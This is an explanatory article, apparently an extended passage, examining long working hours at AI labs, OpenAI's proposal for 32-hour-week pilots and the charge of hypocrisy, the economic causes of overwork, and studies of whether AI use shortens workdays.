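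Several headlines turned this into a broader claim. TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked?* reported that Altman had ruled out a four-*day* week, and Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, reported that he had ruled out any shorter week at all. A four-hour week is an eighth of the 32 hours in OpenAI's paper, so someone could easily dismiss a four-hour week and still expect a 32-hour one. Altman may have misspoken or been alluding to *The 4-Hour Workweek*, a 2007 bestseller. Still, the headlines probably reflected the overall message of the interview. Altman went on to say that after superintelligence people will be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be", and that they will complain about it but secretly be happy.

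His two reasons were that people always think of new things to want and to make for each other, and that they judge how they are doing by comparing themselves with others. TechSpot objected that this seems to assume people have satisfying, creative careers, and that those in monotonous jobs would surely take fewer hours for the same pay. That is a fair objection to the first reason.

The second reason is stronger, but it arguably supports OpenAI's paper. If people care about their rank, anyone who cuts their hours alone falls behind, but the ranking stays the same if everyone cuts them together. That would explain why shorter weeks rarely come about on their own, and would give governments a reason to encourage them. Altman's forecast doesn't strictly contradict the proposal, since people often recommend things they don't expect to happen, but it does suggest that OpenAI's chief executive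 has little confidence that shorter weeks will become widespread.

Tangermann took the interview as an example of technology leaders switching from saying that AI will free people from work to saying that it will let them do more. But executives have made both claims for years, and Altman doesn't fit the pattern very well. In July 2025, nine months before the paper, he posted that people would do far more than before and that "ability and expectation will both go up", as quoted in TechSpot's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. Other leaders still make the older claim. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said that AI could bring a three-day week, according to The Business Index's *Jeff Bezos Predicts Three-Day Workweeks From AI After Amazon Cut 30,000 Jobs* (October 2026).

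At a Meta staff meeting in July 2026, an employee asked chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth whether the company could use productivity gains from AI to revive "Meta Days", a cancelled scheme that had given staff a few extra days off. Bosworth replied, "Stop asking about Meta Days. It's very dumb," according to *Meta’s CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (Stan, 2026). He hoped that staff would use any extra time to "do even more and cooler stuff" for Meta's users, and said he did the same with a spare hour. TechRadar reported that he also suggested the employee ask their parents what they thought of constantly requesting days off "as a career strategy".

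Bosworth later apologized for coming down "too hard" and acknowledged that the question might have been a joke. Nothing in Stan's account suggests that he changed his mind about how Meta should use the gains. He wants it to use the whole gain to produce more, the opposite of what OpenAI's pilots would do.

The request was also small compared with a four-day week. TechRadar reports that Meta gives employees four weeks of holiday a year and two extra "choice days". A four-day week would free about 48 more days a year, one for each working week, while Meta Days had provided only a few.

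Andrew Feldman's remarks are the harshest of the three, but he aimed them at a narrower group. Feldman is chief executive of Cerebras, which makes AI chips and is more a supplier to the industry than an AI lab. Fortune's *Workplace Culture* page reported on 9 August 2026, the day before the BBC article, that he finds it "mind-boggling" that people think they can work 38 hours a week, have work-life balance and be successful. He told aspiring entrepreneurs that they need to work "every waking minute", which would literally be 112 hours a week for someone who sleeps eight hours a night.

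Feldman was giving career advice to founders, who usually own a large share of their companies, so it would be a stretch to read it as a forecast about employees. Fortune adds that the advice echoes Yuan, who also predicted a three-day week. Yuan might reply that founders are a special case, but a founder who works every waking minute would probably find it hard to run a company on a three-day week.

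### Is the charge of hypocrisy fair?

Many retellings of the BBC article implied that AI companies recommend a shorter working week to others but don't give it to their own staff. Allwork.Space said so most directly, writing that OpenAI "didn't actually trial the four-day workweek it was encouraging others to adopt".

The charge of hypocrisy fits only OpenAI well. Allwork.Space also names Anthropic among the companies that have insisted AI will bring a four-day week, but it doesn't quote any such statement, and Burleigh lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who predict heavy losses of office jobs. Bosworth has told Meta's staff plainly to expect more work. Google's forecast was one director's view in a marketing post more than three years old, which is weak grounds for accusing the whole company of hypocrisy.

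The case against OpenAI starts with its former employee's account of weeks of at least 70 hours, and with the lack of a four-day trial. TechSpot's article on French-Owen's account of the Codex sprint adds that, according to others it doesn't identify, weeks of five 12-hour days (60 hours) or even six 14-hour days (84 hours) were common. OpenAI also needs nobody's permission to run a pilot. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made this point about another idea in OpenAI's paper, giving the public a say in how AI systems behave. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that OpenAI could do that "tomorrow" but instead asks governments to make the industry do it. A 32-hour trial in a single department would be even easier to run.

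But the dates don't support Allwork.Space's wording. The former employee left in 2025, at least three months before OpenAI published its proposal in April 2026, so OpenAI was not yet encouraging anyone to try a four-day week, at least not in this paper. TechSpot more carefully wrote only that the company did not try one "while they were there". The testimony is not evidence of what OpenAI has done since April 2026.

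There seems to be no public report of a 32-hour pilot at OpenAI or any other AI lab, before or after the paper. A lab could have run one quietly, but OpenAI had just recommended such trials and would have had good reason to publicise its own. OpenAI has therefore probably not followed its own suggestion, though this conclusion rests on the absence of reports and not on the former employee's account. The closest examples come from outside the labs. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) describes a software startup whose chief executive moved it to 32 hours with no change in pay, and credited AI. Microsoft's Japanese arm also tried a four-day week, before ChatGPT existed.

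OpenAI's best defence is that the paper is about a later stage of AI, when routine work has shrunk and costs have fallen. This defence works for a permanent four-day week but less well for a pilot, which is meant to test whether the conditions are right. The Decoder also quotes OpenAI as saying in the paper that the transition to superintelligence is "already underway". If AI has reduced routine work anywhere, it should have done so at the companies that build it and use it most.

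The requirement to hold output constant is a bigger obstacle. A lab trying to release better models faster than its rivals wants to increase output, so it would be a poor place for such a trial even if AI had doubled everyone's speed. Long hours also make the target harder to reach, since going from 70 hours to 32 with no loss of output would require people to produce about 2.2 times as much per hour, compared with 1.25 times if they started from a 40-hour week. If OpenAI cut a 70-hour week by a fifth, the same proportion as in its proposed pilots, staff would still work 56 hours.

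OpenAI proposed incentives for voluntary trials of a shorter week, not a limit that would also bind its competitors. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, contrasts this with the 35-hour week in the German car industry, which rests on binding agreements between unions and employers. If OpenAI had proposed a binding limit, it could fairly have said that it favoured a rule for everyone but did not want to go first, just as someone can support higher taxes without voluntarily paying more. But a voluntary scheme depends on some companies going first, and OpenAI has given no public reason why it should not be among them.

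On the evidence so far, "hypocrisy" is somewhat too strong a word. OpenAI recommended an experiment, under conditions that its own business may not meet, and never claimed to offer its staff a four-day week. But critics can fairly fault the company for not saying whether it would take part.

### The paper as public relations

Some critics think the proposals were never meant to lead anywhere. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that the paper's ideas would not emerge without huge political effort. On that reading, he called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", quoted by Goldman (2026) in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Salvaggio called it marketing copy presented as policy. Paul Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, called it reputation management.

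Salvaggio and Nemitz base this mainly on OpenAI's lobbying. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, although the bill included outside audits and incident reports much like those the paper now recommends. This is good evidence that OpenAI may oppose a law containing ideas it supports in a policy paper. It is weaker evidence about working hours, since neither critic cites OpenAI lobbying against a shorter week.

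Other readers were more generous. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in the debate but that its paper deserves to be taken seriously as a way of setting the agenda. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* also advised readers to be wary of the company's motives, but found the paper more visionary than anything governments had produced.

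Soribel Feliz, a former adviser on AI policy in the US Senate, credited OpenAI with putting its ideas on paper, but said that most of them were old and that the difficulty lies in building "real mechanisms to achieve them". The sentence on pilots of a 32-hour, four-day week has this problem. It doesn't say how large the incentives should be, who would pay for them, or how an employer would check that output had stayed constant. Such a check is fairly easy in a call centre and very hard in a research team.

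OpenAI's spending may be a better guide to its intentions than the paper. Alongside the proposals, it offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible recipients. Some of that money could still go to a study of shorter weeks. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, has committed an initial $250 million to preparing for AI's economic effects. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba say that this money will fund pilots "at a meaningful scale". They discuss wage insurance, help for people looking for work, new taxes and public wealth funds, but do not mention a shorter working week.

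## Why do people at AI companies work such long hours?

Competition is the most common explanation for the long hours, but there must be other causes, since companies in many industries compete without anyone working 90 hours a week. AI staff own shares that may be worth millions, and many believe the next few years will determine the technology's future. Companies look for people who want such work, and some employees fear a bad review if they work less. More recently, AI agents have begun to run overnight and stop when they need an answer from a person, which gives staff a reason to check on them at night. There seems to be no study of how much each cause contributes.

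### Competition to release first

TechSpot attributes part of the workload to companies improving their models, building computing infrastructure and adding AI features to products at the same time. Microsoft's Aparna Chennapragada told Olsen and Bobrowsky that the time between a research breakthrough and a product had shrunk from several years to "the gap between Thursday and Friday". That is an exaggeration, but a delay can hurt a company. Orosz gives the example of Magic.dev, a startup that raised $515 million and claimed its model could take in 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) at once, when most models could take in fewer than 100,000. A year later, Google's model could take in 2 million and Anthropic's 1 million, and Magic.dev still had not released its own.

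Some founders cite competition. In *This 22-year-old CEO still demands 80-hour workweeks after backlash* (Mikhail, 2024), Daksh Gupta, head of the AI startup Greptile, says his team of six works long hours "because we're trying to outwork our competition".

A hypothetical game shows why a company has little reason to slow down alone. Two labs are racing for a first release worth 100 points, and a lab that works long hours loses 10 points because staff get tired and resign. If both work equally hard, each has an even chance of winning. If only one works long hours, it wins 80% of the time. Each lab therefore averages 50 points if neither works long hours and 40 if both do. If only one does, it averages 70 and the other averages 20.

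| | Lab B works normal hours | Lab B works long hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A works normal hours | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| Lab A works long hours | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Each lab gains 20 points by working long hours, whatever the other does. Both therefore work long hours and end up with 40 points each, although they would have had 50 each if both had kept normal hours.

Executives and researchers at the labs increasingly see a similar trap in AI development as a whole, a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees from all the major Western labs had asked the US government to help pace AI progress. They were worried about the speed of AI development, not their working hours. But a lab that can't safely delay a model by itself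 will also find it hard to give its staff weekends off unless other labs do the same.

In the game, longer hours make a lab faster, but the evidence for that is mixed. Orosz points out that Cognition's Devin was among the least-mentioned AI tools in a 2025 survey of the newsletter's readers, despite the company's 80-hour weeks. If its founder's account is right, DeepSeek competes without routine overtime.

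Cost is probably part of the reason labs lengthen the week instead of hiring more people, a choice that competition also doesn't explain. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic was spending over $100,000 per employee per month by November 2026. That is at least $1.2 million a year, about three times the highest base salary it was advertising for staff software engineers, so much of it is probably shares.

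A salaried engineer costs about the same whether they work 40 hours a week or 70. Over 48 weeks, $1.2 million in pay comes to $625 an hour at 40 hours a week and $357 at 70. The employer can therefore benefit even if the last 30 hours are much less productive than the first 40. New hires also take time to learn the work, although Anthropic was recruiting heavily too, with more than 500 open positions in August.

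### Shares worth millions

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*). OpenAI's pay in shares averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

The $44 million average is misleading because early employees own so much. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that 600 early employees hold over $100 million each, while up to 2,800 employees hold over $10 million. Many other employees are new, and the investor Paul Kedrosky puts median tenure at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

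Orosz argues that most people would refuse to work 80-hour weeks indefinitely for less pay than a 40-hour job, but would "obviously" work them for one to three years for $10 million. The money probably explains why people take these jobs, but it is a weaker explanation of why they come in on a particular Saturday, because one employee's work barely affects the share price.

An engineer with $44 million of shares in a company valued at $1.5 trillion owns about 0.003% of it. If the engineer worked an extra 1,000 hours in a year, or about 20 a week, and this added $10 million to the company's value, the engineer's shares would gain about $293, or 29 cents per extra hour. A founder who owned 20% of a startup would gain $2 million from the same increase. Shares therefore give founders a strong reason to work longer, and a reason to push their teams to do the same. For employees, the main financial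 reward for extra hours more likely comes from a good review, a promotion or the next grant of shares.

### When an hour of work produces more

Higher productivity can lead people to work either more or less. Suppose an engineer earns $100 an hour and works 50 hours a week. AI then doubles the engineer's hourly output, and the employer doubles the hourly pay. Each hour off now costs the engineer $200 in lost pay, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the *substitution effect*. But the engineer also earns $10,000 a week instead of $5,000 for the same hours, and so can better afford to work less. This is the *income effect*.

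Which effect is larger depends on how quickly extra money loses value to the person. Before the raise, the engineer valued the last hour's pay and an hour of free time equally, at 100 points each, or one point per dollar of pay. The table shows two possible reactions to the raise, with illustrative final hours.

| | Before the raise | Substitution effect wins | Income effect wins |
|---|---|---|---|
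| Hourly pay | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| Value of one more dollar, at 50 hours a week | 1 point | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| Value of one more hour's pay | 100 points | 140 points | 60 points |
| Value of one more hour of free time | 100 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Hours the engineer chooses | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Weekly pay | $5,000 | $11,600 | $7,600 |

The engineer who still values money highly works eight hours more. The other works 12 hours less and still earns 52% more than before. If an extra dollar were worth exactly half a point, the two effects would cancel out and an engineer would keep working 50 hours.

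Average hours fell over the past century as pay rose, which suggests that the income effect was usually stronger. But Revesz notes in a Central European University thesis that the decline seems to have stopped and partly reversed, citing research on long hours among salaried men.

The example also assumes that the employer passes on the whole gain, which is unlikely. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge on a developer who uses AI to far outperform colleagues over a full working day. The employer "captures 100% of the value", while the developer ends up exhausted and doesn't get a matching raise. That developer has little financial reason to work longer but also can't afford to work less.

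Shares an employee already owns are a cleaner test of the income effect, because they make a person richer without raising the reward for the next hour of work. So far the effect looks weak. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), a Chinese account of the new AI fortunes. That is an average of up to $11 million each. A former employee said the luxury purchase colleagues mentioned most was an espresso machine. Several of the newly rich people Olsen and Bobrowsky interviewed said they hadn't had time to spend their money.

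But the people who were still working are a biased sample, because anyone who used the money to retire had already left. Most of the wealth at Anthropic is also still in unsold shares. Staff other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their shares on the first day, and Huxiu reports that many must use pre-arranged selling plans with a 60-day wait. The share price fell below $83 within three trading days, which may have made staff less willing to rely on their shares.

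### Belief in decisive years

Many people in the industry think they are in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They expect it to arrive soon and then improve itself. Orosz describes a belief that the first companies to build AGI will dominate the industry, and that it will be "game over" for most of the others. The coding startup Lovable used the idea in its job adverts, which asked for long hours "with AGI timelines approaching".

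People who expect the next two years to be decisive may accept a schedule they would refuse for a whole career. Anthropic's Josh Batson told Olsen and Bobrowsky that researchers were trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Concern about safety, like ambition, can lead people to work long hours. Batson said the company's aim of building ethical AI motivates him to work hard, and that he and his colleagues want their understanding of the models to grow faster than the models change.

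Orosz doubts that AGI would settle the race so simply, and he warned in 2025 that a pattern meant to last months could last years. A year later, the BBC's sources were still describing 90-hour sprints. Some of the long hours attributed to beliefs about AGI may come from ordinary excitement about new technology. A retired engineer told Orosz that people worked through the night on computers in the 1970s because the technology was new.

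### Who applies and who gets the job

Gupta tells candidates at the first interview that a typical day at Greptile runs from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., with work on Saturdays and sometimes Sundays. After a post about this went viral, Gupta described the response as "20% death threats and 80% job applications". The percentages were surely a joke, but such a warning attracts some people and puts off many more. Orosz notes that long-hours policies exclude many strong candidates, including people with family duties, a long commute or interests outside work. The staff who remain are more likely to be young and to tolerate the schedule.

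Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate admitted that they would not be happy. If the question works, Anthropic will tend to hire people who care about the mission, and they may also be the most willing to work weekends for it.

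Selection helps explain why long hours persist with few public complaints, but not why companies want them. It also doesn't explain the engineers whom Meta reassigned to AI against their will, because Meta had hired them for other work.

### Fear and the rat race

Some staff have a more direct reason to stay late: they fear losing their jobs. The former OpenAI employee described "cut-throat" reviews, and Meta's job cuts included roughly 600 in its AI division in October 2025. But fear is a poor explanation for the hours of top researchers, because rivals were trying to hire them with multimillion-dollar offers at the time. It better explains the hours of engineers on ordinary teams, who are easier to replace and get fewer such offers.

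Even without the threat of dismissal, staff may work long hours to prove their commitment. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor studied this in large law firms in *Rat Race Redux* (1996). Partners share the firm's income, so a partner who works little costs the others money. The partners therefore want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who are naturally inclined to work hard. They can't observe that inclination directly, so they look at the hours an associate bills to clients. Associates know this and bill more hours, until they are working inefficiently long weeks. Landers and colleagues found support for this explanation in data they collected from two large firms.

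The same logic applies to a hypothetical lab with a normal 50-hour week, where a promotion is worth $100,000. Keen engineers value the free time they would lose by working one extra hour a week for a year at $2,000, while the others value it at $5,000. The lab wants to promote only the keen engineers but can't tell who they are.

1. If the lab promotes everyone who works 60 hours, the less keen engineers give up $50,000 of free time for a $100,000 promotion. They work 60 hours too, and the lab learns nothing.
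2. At 70 hours, the promotion would cost them the full $100,000, so they stop competing for it.
3. The keen engineers work 70 hours at a cost of $40,000 each, and still come out $60,000 ahead.

A keen engineer who was the only one to cut back from 70 hours to 60 would gain free time worth $20,000 but lose the $100,000 promotion. If managers could see who was keen, they could promote the same people even if they worked only 50 hours. The extra 20 hours are therefore wasted unless they produce at least $40,000 worth of work. A 60-hour limit for everyone would shorten the week, but the lab would then need another way to identify keen engineers, which may be why employers resist such limits.

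Surveys of lawyers are consistent with this. Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007) describes a survey in which most respondents would have accepted a pay cut proportional to a cut in their hours, but partners and consultants mostly rejected the idea. WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024) reports that over half of the youngest associates in a 2024 survey said they would take less pay for fewer billable hours. However, accepting a pay cut is easier in a survey than in practice, and few of these lawyers had to act on their answers.

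Long hours also go with faster raises in other well-paid jobs. *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market* (Gicheva, 2013) found that among people working more than 47 hours a week, wages grew about 1% more a year for every five extra hours worked. If that held for a decade, someone who worked 60 hours a week instead of 50 would end up earning roughly a fifth more while working a fifth more hours. This is a correlation, and people who enjoy their work may both stay later and do it better.

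Another study, *Agglomeration and Hours Worked*, looked for rat races in large cities, where young professionals have more rivals nearby. Young lawyers there averaged 50.3 hours a week, compared with 48.3 in smaller cities, while the hours of middle-aged male lawyers differed little by city size. The pattern fits the model, but a two-hour difference is small compared with a 90-hour week.

A rat race could plausibly explain the long hours at AI labs, but so far only by analogy. Lab employees own shares in their company, so a colleague who does little costs them money, much as in a law partnership. Research results also depend partly on luck, which could tempt managers to judge people by their hours. But labs don't bill by the hour, and managers can look at an engineer's code or experiments instead.

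When leaders talk about how many hours they work or expect, ambitious employees could easily take those numbers as targets. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the company's AI staff that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity", according to Orosz. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spoken publicly about his own 90-hour weeks.

### Agents that wait for answers

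An AI agent can work while its user sleeps, but it often needs guidance partway through a task, and if it gets stuck at midnight it may do nothing until morning. Marginal Revolution's *The new agentic O-ring world* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal story about Sharma, a 27-year-old founder who gave up a regular sleep schedule because the cost of leaving agents blocked for eight hours was "way too high". Pezaris, of the startup Proxon, typically works from 7:30 a.m. to 2 a.m. and estimates that agents make the company 30 times faster. Each minute off feels like a missed chance to do a week's work. This is an extreme form of the substitution effect, in which people work more because time off now seems to mean giving up far more than it used to.

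Other people have rearranged their evenings and nights around agents. Sky Yang, the 22-year-old head of Imagine AI, left a Chinese New Year party early to check on an agent, according to The Star's *Sorry, Mom, you're chatting with an AI agent, not your son* (2026). Generative AI for Curious People's *Agentphasic sleep* describes a developer, Matt Wiese, who napped when he reached the usage limit on his Claude subscription and returned to his desk when the limit reset, five hours after the usage window began. It also quotes a post, probably at least half joking, in which Sam Altman said he was switching to several short sleeps a day because OpenAI's coding agent was too good to miss.

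People may work long hours as much out of habit as because the work is valuable. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, told Axios (*AI agents are scrambling power users' brains*, 2026) that agents "operate like slot machines", because a prompt sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails badly. He slept poorly for months after starting to use them and eventually needed medication.

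These accounts come mostly from founders, who keep much of the value their extra hours create. Rousseau also thinks founders are especially prone to the habit. There is little evidence that employees at the big labs get up at night for their agents. Overnight agents can't have started the long weeks, since French-Owen's Codex team was working until midnight in 2025 to build one. Agents can also limit the working day. Yegge finds that supervising them leaves him mostly difficult decisions and makes him need more sleep, and he considers four hours a day a realistic pace.

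### Are the hours freely chosen?

Researchers and executives told Olsen and Bobrowsky that their long hours were a choice, even as they complained of exhaustion and lost time with family and friends. They are also very well paid. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics* reports research by the economist Alexandre Mas in which the average worker would give up 20% of their pay to avoid the possibility of working nights and weekends. On a salary of $400,000, that would be $80,000. Blockworks' *AI makes work (for now)* reports that the median new engineer at Anthropic earns $1.3 million a year, many times that amount.

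People can leave, too. The former OpenAI employee found a job with a shorter week, and Amin Shali left Google. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, resigned in July 2026 after telling colleagues she could no longer keep up the pace.

These workers seem to have had limited choice over their hours, though the usual reply is that they chose a job and the hours came with it. Weng could leave, but apparently could not stay in the same role at a slower pace. The Meta engineers had to accept reassignment or quit. Quitting can be expensive, because companies usually hand over shares in instalments, and a person who leaves early typically loses the shares they have not yet received.

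Research on ordinary workers supports part of this reply. *Work Hours Mismatch*, by Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, used records from Washington State and found that workers have limited discretion over their hours at a given employer, and that their actual hours differ from their ideal by about 15% on average. But unlike at AI labs, the mismatch was mainly that workers wanted longer hours than their employers offered, and it was worst for people on low wages.

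The rat race also weakens the argument from choice. Every engineer in the example above freely chooses to work 70 hours, and each is right to do so as long as the others do. But they might all prefer a world in which 50 hours was enough to show commitment.

"Freely chosen" is therefore a fair description of the hours worked by a star researcher with offers from several labs, but not of those worked by a drafted engineer at Meta. Most employees are probably somewhere in between. A good test would be whether an employee could move to a 45-hour week on proportionally lower pay and still get interesting projects. If not, employees are free to leave but have little control over their hours.

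### What happens to hours as AI improves

The explanations lead to different forecasts.

| Cause | Likely effect of better AI on hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Up at first, possibly down later | Each hour of human work counts for more, until AI can do most of it |
| Shares | Down for people who can sell, up for those still earning grants | Wealth makes leisure affordable, but rising share prices make the next grant more valuable |
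| Belief in decisive years | Up | Better models make AGI seem closer |
| Selection | Little direct effect | The same kind of people still apply |
| Fear of losing a job | Up | AI can do more of an employee's work |
| Rat race | Little change, or up | Staff still compete to look committed, even if each task takes less time |
| Agents that need answers | Up, then down | Agents first become worth supervising all night, then need less supervision |

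The forecast for agents depends on how long they can work alone. An agent that needs help after 30 minutes is idle for seven and a half hours of an eight-hour night. One that can work alone for seven hours, as Anthropic says Claude can on some tasks, is idle for only one. As of February 2026, agents still needed a good deal of supervision, and *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a comparison with a toddler.

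Better agents would remove the reason to wake up at 3 a.m., but they would not make anyone go home earlier, because a company could give its staff more agents to manage. That is close to what Bosworth wants Meta's employees to do with their spare time. The rat race could even get worse if AI writes most of the code, because managers may find it harder to see what each engineer contributed and rely more on who is online at midnight. The economist Tyler Cowen writes in Marginal Revolution that he still expects AI to bring more leisure eventually, but "not just yet".

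The income effect may get a clearer test sooner than that, when another 35% of the shares held by Anthropic's ordinary staff become eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 earnings. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich employees would leave. Outsiders could see departures fairly easily, but only colleagues would know if people stayed and stopped working Saturdays.

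## Does using AI shorten the working day?

AI makes many tasks faster, but there is little evidence so far that it shortens the working day. Danish workers who took up chatbots showed no change in their recorded hours. In the United States, weekly hours in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT rose after its release. South Korean workers who used AI said it cut their working time slightly, but they seem to have spent much of the time saved on breaks at work. All three findings concern ordinary workers, and the American one leaves out the technology sector, so they are only indirect evidence about AI labs.

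### Eight months inside a technology company

The study that most closely resembles working at an AI lab comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student, spent eight months observing a US technology company of about 200 people, where staff had broad access to AI tools. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* reports that she was on site two days a week from April to December 2025. Ye sat in on meetings, watched how people planned their days, and held more than 40 interviews about what had changed since staff began using AI. She and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor, described the results in Harvard Business Review in February 2026 under the title "AI Doesn't Reduce Work, It Intensifies It".

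Work intensification means more tasks, a faster pace or fewer breaks in the same job, with or without longer hours. In an interview with Counts for the university, Ye described how work intensified at this company. People took on work that would once have gone to a colleague or that nobody would have attempted, so the time AI saved on familiar tasks went on unfamiliar ones. For instance, if a designer writes code that an engineer would have written, the company may get its code sooner, but the designer's week is no shorter and the engineer may have to check the code.

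People also sent prompts at lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when an idea came to mind, because writing one takes little effort. This habit stretches the workday span much more than it adds to working time. Someone who stops at 6 p.m. and spends two minutes on a prompt at 9 p.m. adds three hours to the span but only two minutes of work. The evening is still less restful, especially if the answer needs a follow-up.

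Many employees also kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code, drafted documents or attended meetings. They may produce more per hour this way, but they have to keep track of every task and switch between them. Ye said the workday became denser and more mentally demanding, which can happen without anyone staying later.

Employees often did all this "without being asked to do so", and at first they found it exciting. Ye warned of a cycle in which people produce more, managers come to expect more, and the extra effort becomes the norm. Employees spoke of momentum when they described working with AI from moment to moment, but of feeling busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Researchers who ask only whether AI helps with a task will therefore probably miss the strain.

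The study is good evidence that AI can add work and of how it does so, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Ye and Ranganathan studied one company and did not compare it with a similar company that wasn't using AI. Their published account gives no before-and-after figure for hours worked. The staff might have become busier anyway, for example because the company was growing. Ye could see people working through lunch, but probably had to rely mostly on interviews to learn what they did at home. Ye and Ranganathan published their account while the research was still in progress.

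Ye suggested that companies adopt an "AI practice", with planned pauses before big decisions, protected time for focused work, and batched updates. These measures could make the working day less fragmented, but they might not shorten it, because none of them limits the total amount of work.

### What computer logs show

ActivTrak sells software that records what employees do on their work computers, so its data on workdays at thousands of companies doesn't depend on memory. *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, which it published on 29 October 2026, is based on 9,140 office workers at 467 companies between April and September. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026), the average workday span was 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users and 7.6 hours for non-users, a gap of 48 to 90 minutes.

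The longest of these spans, 9.1 hours, comes to 45.5 hours over a five-day week, including breaks. That is about half of a 90-hour sprint week at an AI lab.

ActivTrak classed users as light if they spent less than 10 minutes a day in AI tools, regular if they spent 10 to 45 minutes, and heavy if they spent more than 45 minutes over at least five sessions. Heavy users switched between applications about 15% more often than non-users. They worked without interruption for an average of 37.8 minutes at a time, compared with 48.2 minutes for light users. That fits Ye's description of people juggling several jobs, although ActivTrak compared different people, not the same people before and after they started using AI.

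Tech Times UK reports AI users' spans only as a range, but its other figures suggest where heavy users fall in it. Work outside scheduled hours made up 31.9% of non-users' workday, or about 145 minutes if the percentage refers to the span. Heavy users did 18 minutes more, or about 163 minutes, which was 32.3% of their day. Their span would then be 163 ÷ 0.323, or about 505 minutes (8.4 hours). On this reading, the heaviest users had the shortest days of any AI users, and people who used AI less had the 9.1-hour days in the headline. That would be odd if AI itself lengthened the day.

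People with long days may simply use AI more. A manager with too much to do has a good reason to try a chatbot, and someone at a computer for nine hours has more chances to open one than someone there for seven. Non-users may also include more people in part-time or routine jobs. Tech Times UK points out that the analysis can't show that AI causes longer hours. ActivTrak's Gabriela Mauch said that AI "contributes to longer workdays", which goes further than the data allow.

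ActivTrak's other publications from the same year cast further doubt on the October headline. In *Moving Beyond the Hype* (2026), Altemus, who manages the company's research lab, reported that the most advanced AI users had a shorter workday span than those in the tier below. The article claims in a heading that "deep integration drives shorter workdays", which infers cause from correlation as the October headline did, but in the opposite direction. The most advanced group also had only 2,369 people, about 2% of the sample.

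A few months earlier, ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) reported that the workday was shrinking slightly across all the employees it tracked. But the same research found no type of activity on which AI users spent less time, and Fortune (2026) quotes its conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads".

| Published in 2026 | People in the data | Result for the length of the day |
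|---|---|---|
| March | 163,638 | 2% shorter overall |
| Mid-year | 120,620 | Span of 6 hours 46 minutes for the most advanced AI users, 7 hours 5 minutes for the tier below |
| October | 9,140 | Span of 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users, 7.6 hours for non-users |

The mid-year and October data overlap from April to June, but the October spans for AI users are well over an hour longer. AI use can't explain the difference, since both figures are for AI users. ActivTrak must have chosen its sample differently, measured the span differently, or both. A difference in method that shifts the result by more than an hour could easily produce a 48-minute gap between users and non-users.

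ActivTrak could run a better test with the data it already has by following the same people before and after they start using AI and comparing them with colleagues who start later. If AI lengthens the day, the span of each person's workday should grow soon after they start, and not before.

### How much time people think they save

Estimated time savings are larger in surveys than in the logs. Glean, which sells AI search and assistants to companies, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that they also spent 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting". They spent most of that time giving AI the background it needs (2.3 hours), checking its work (2.2) and fixing its mistakes (1.7), according to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*.

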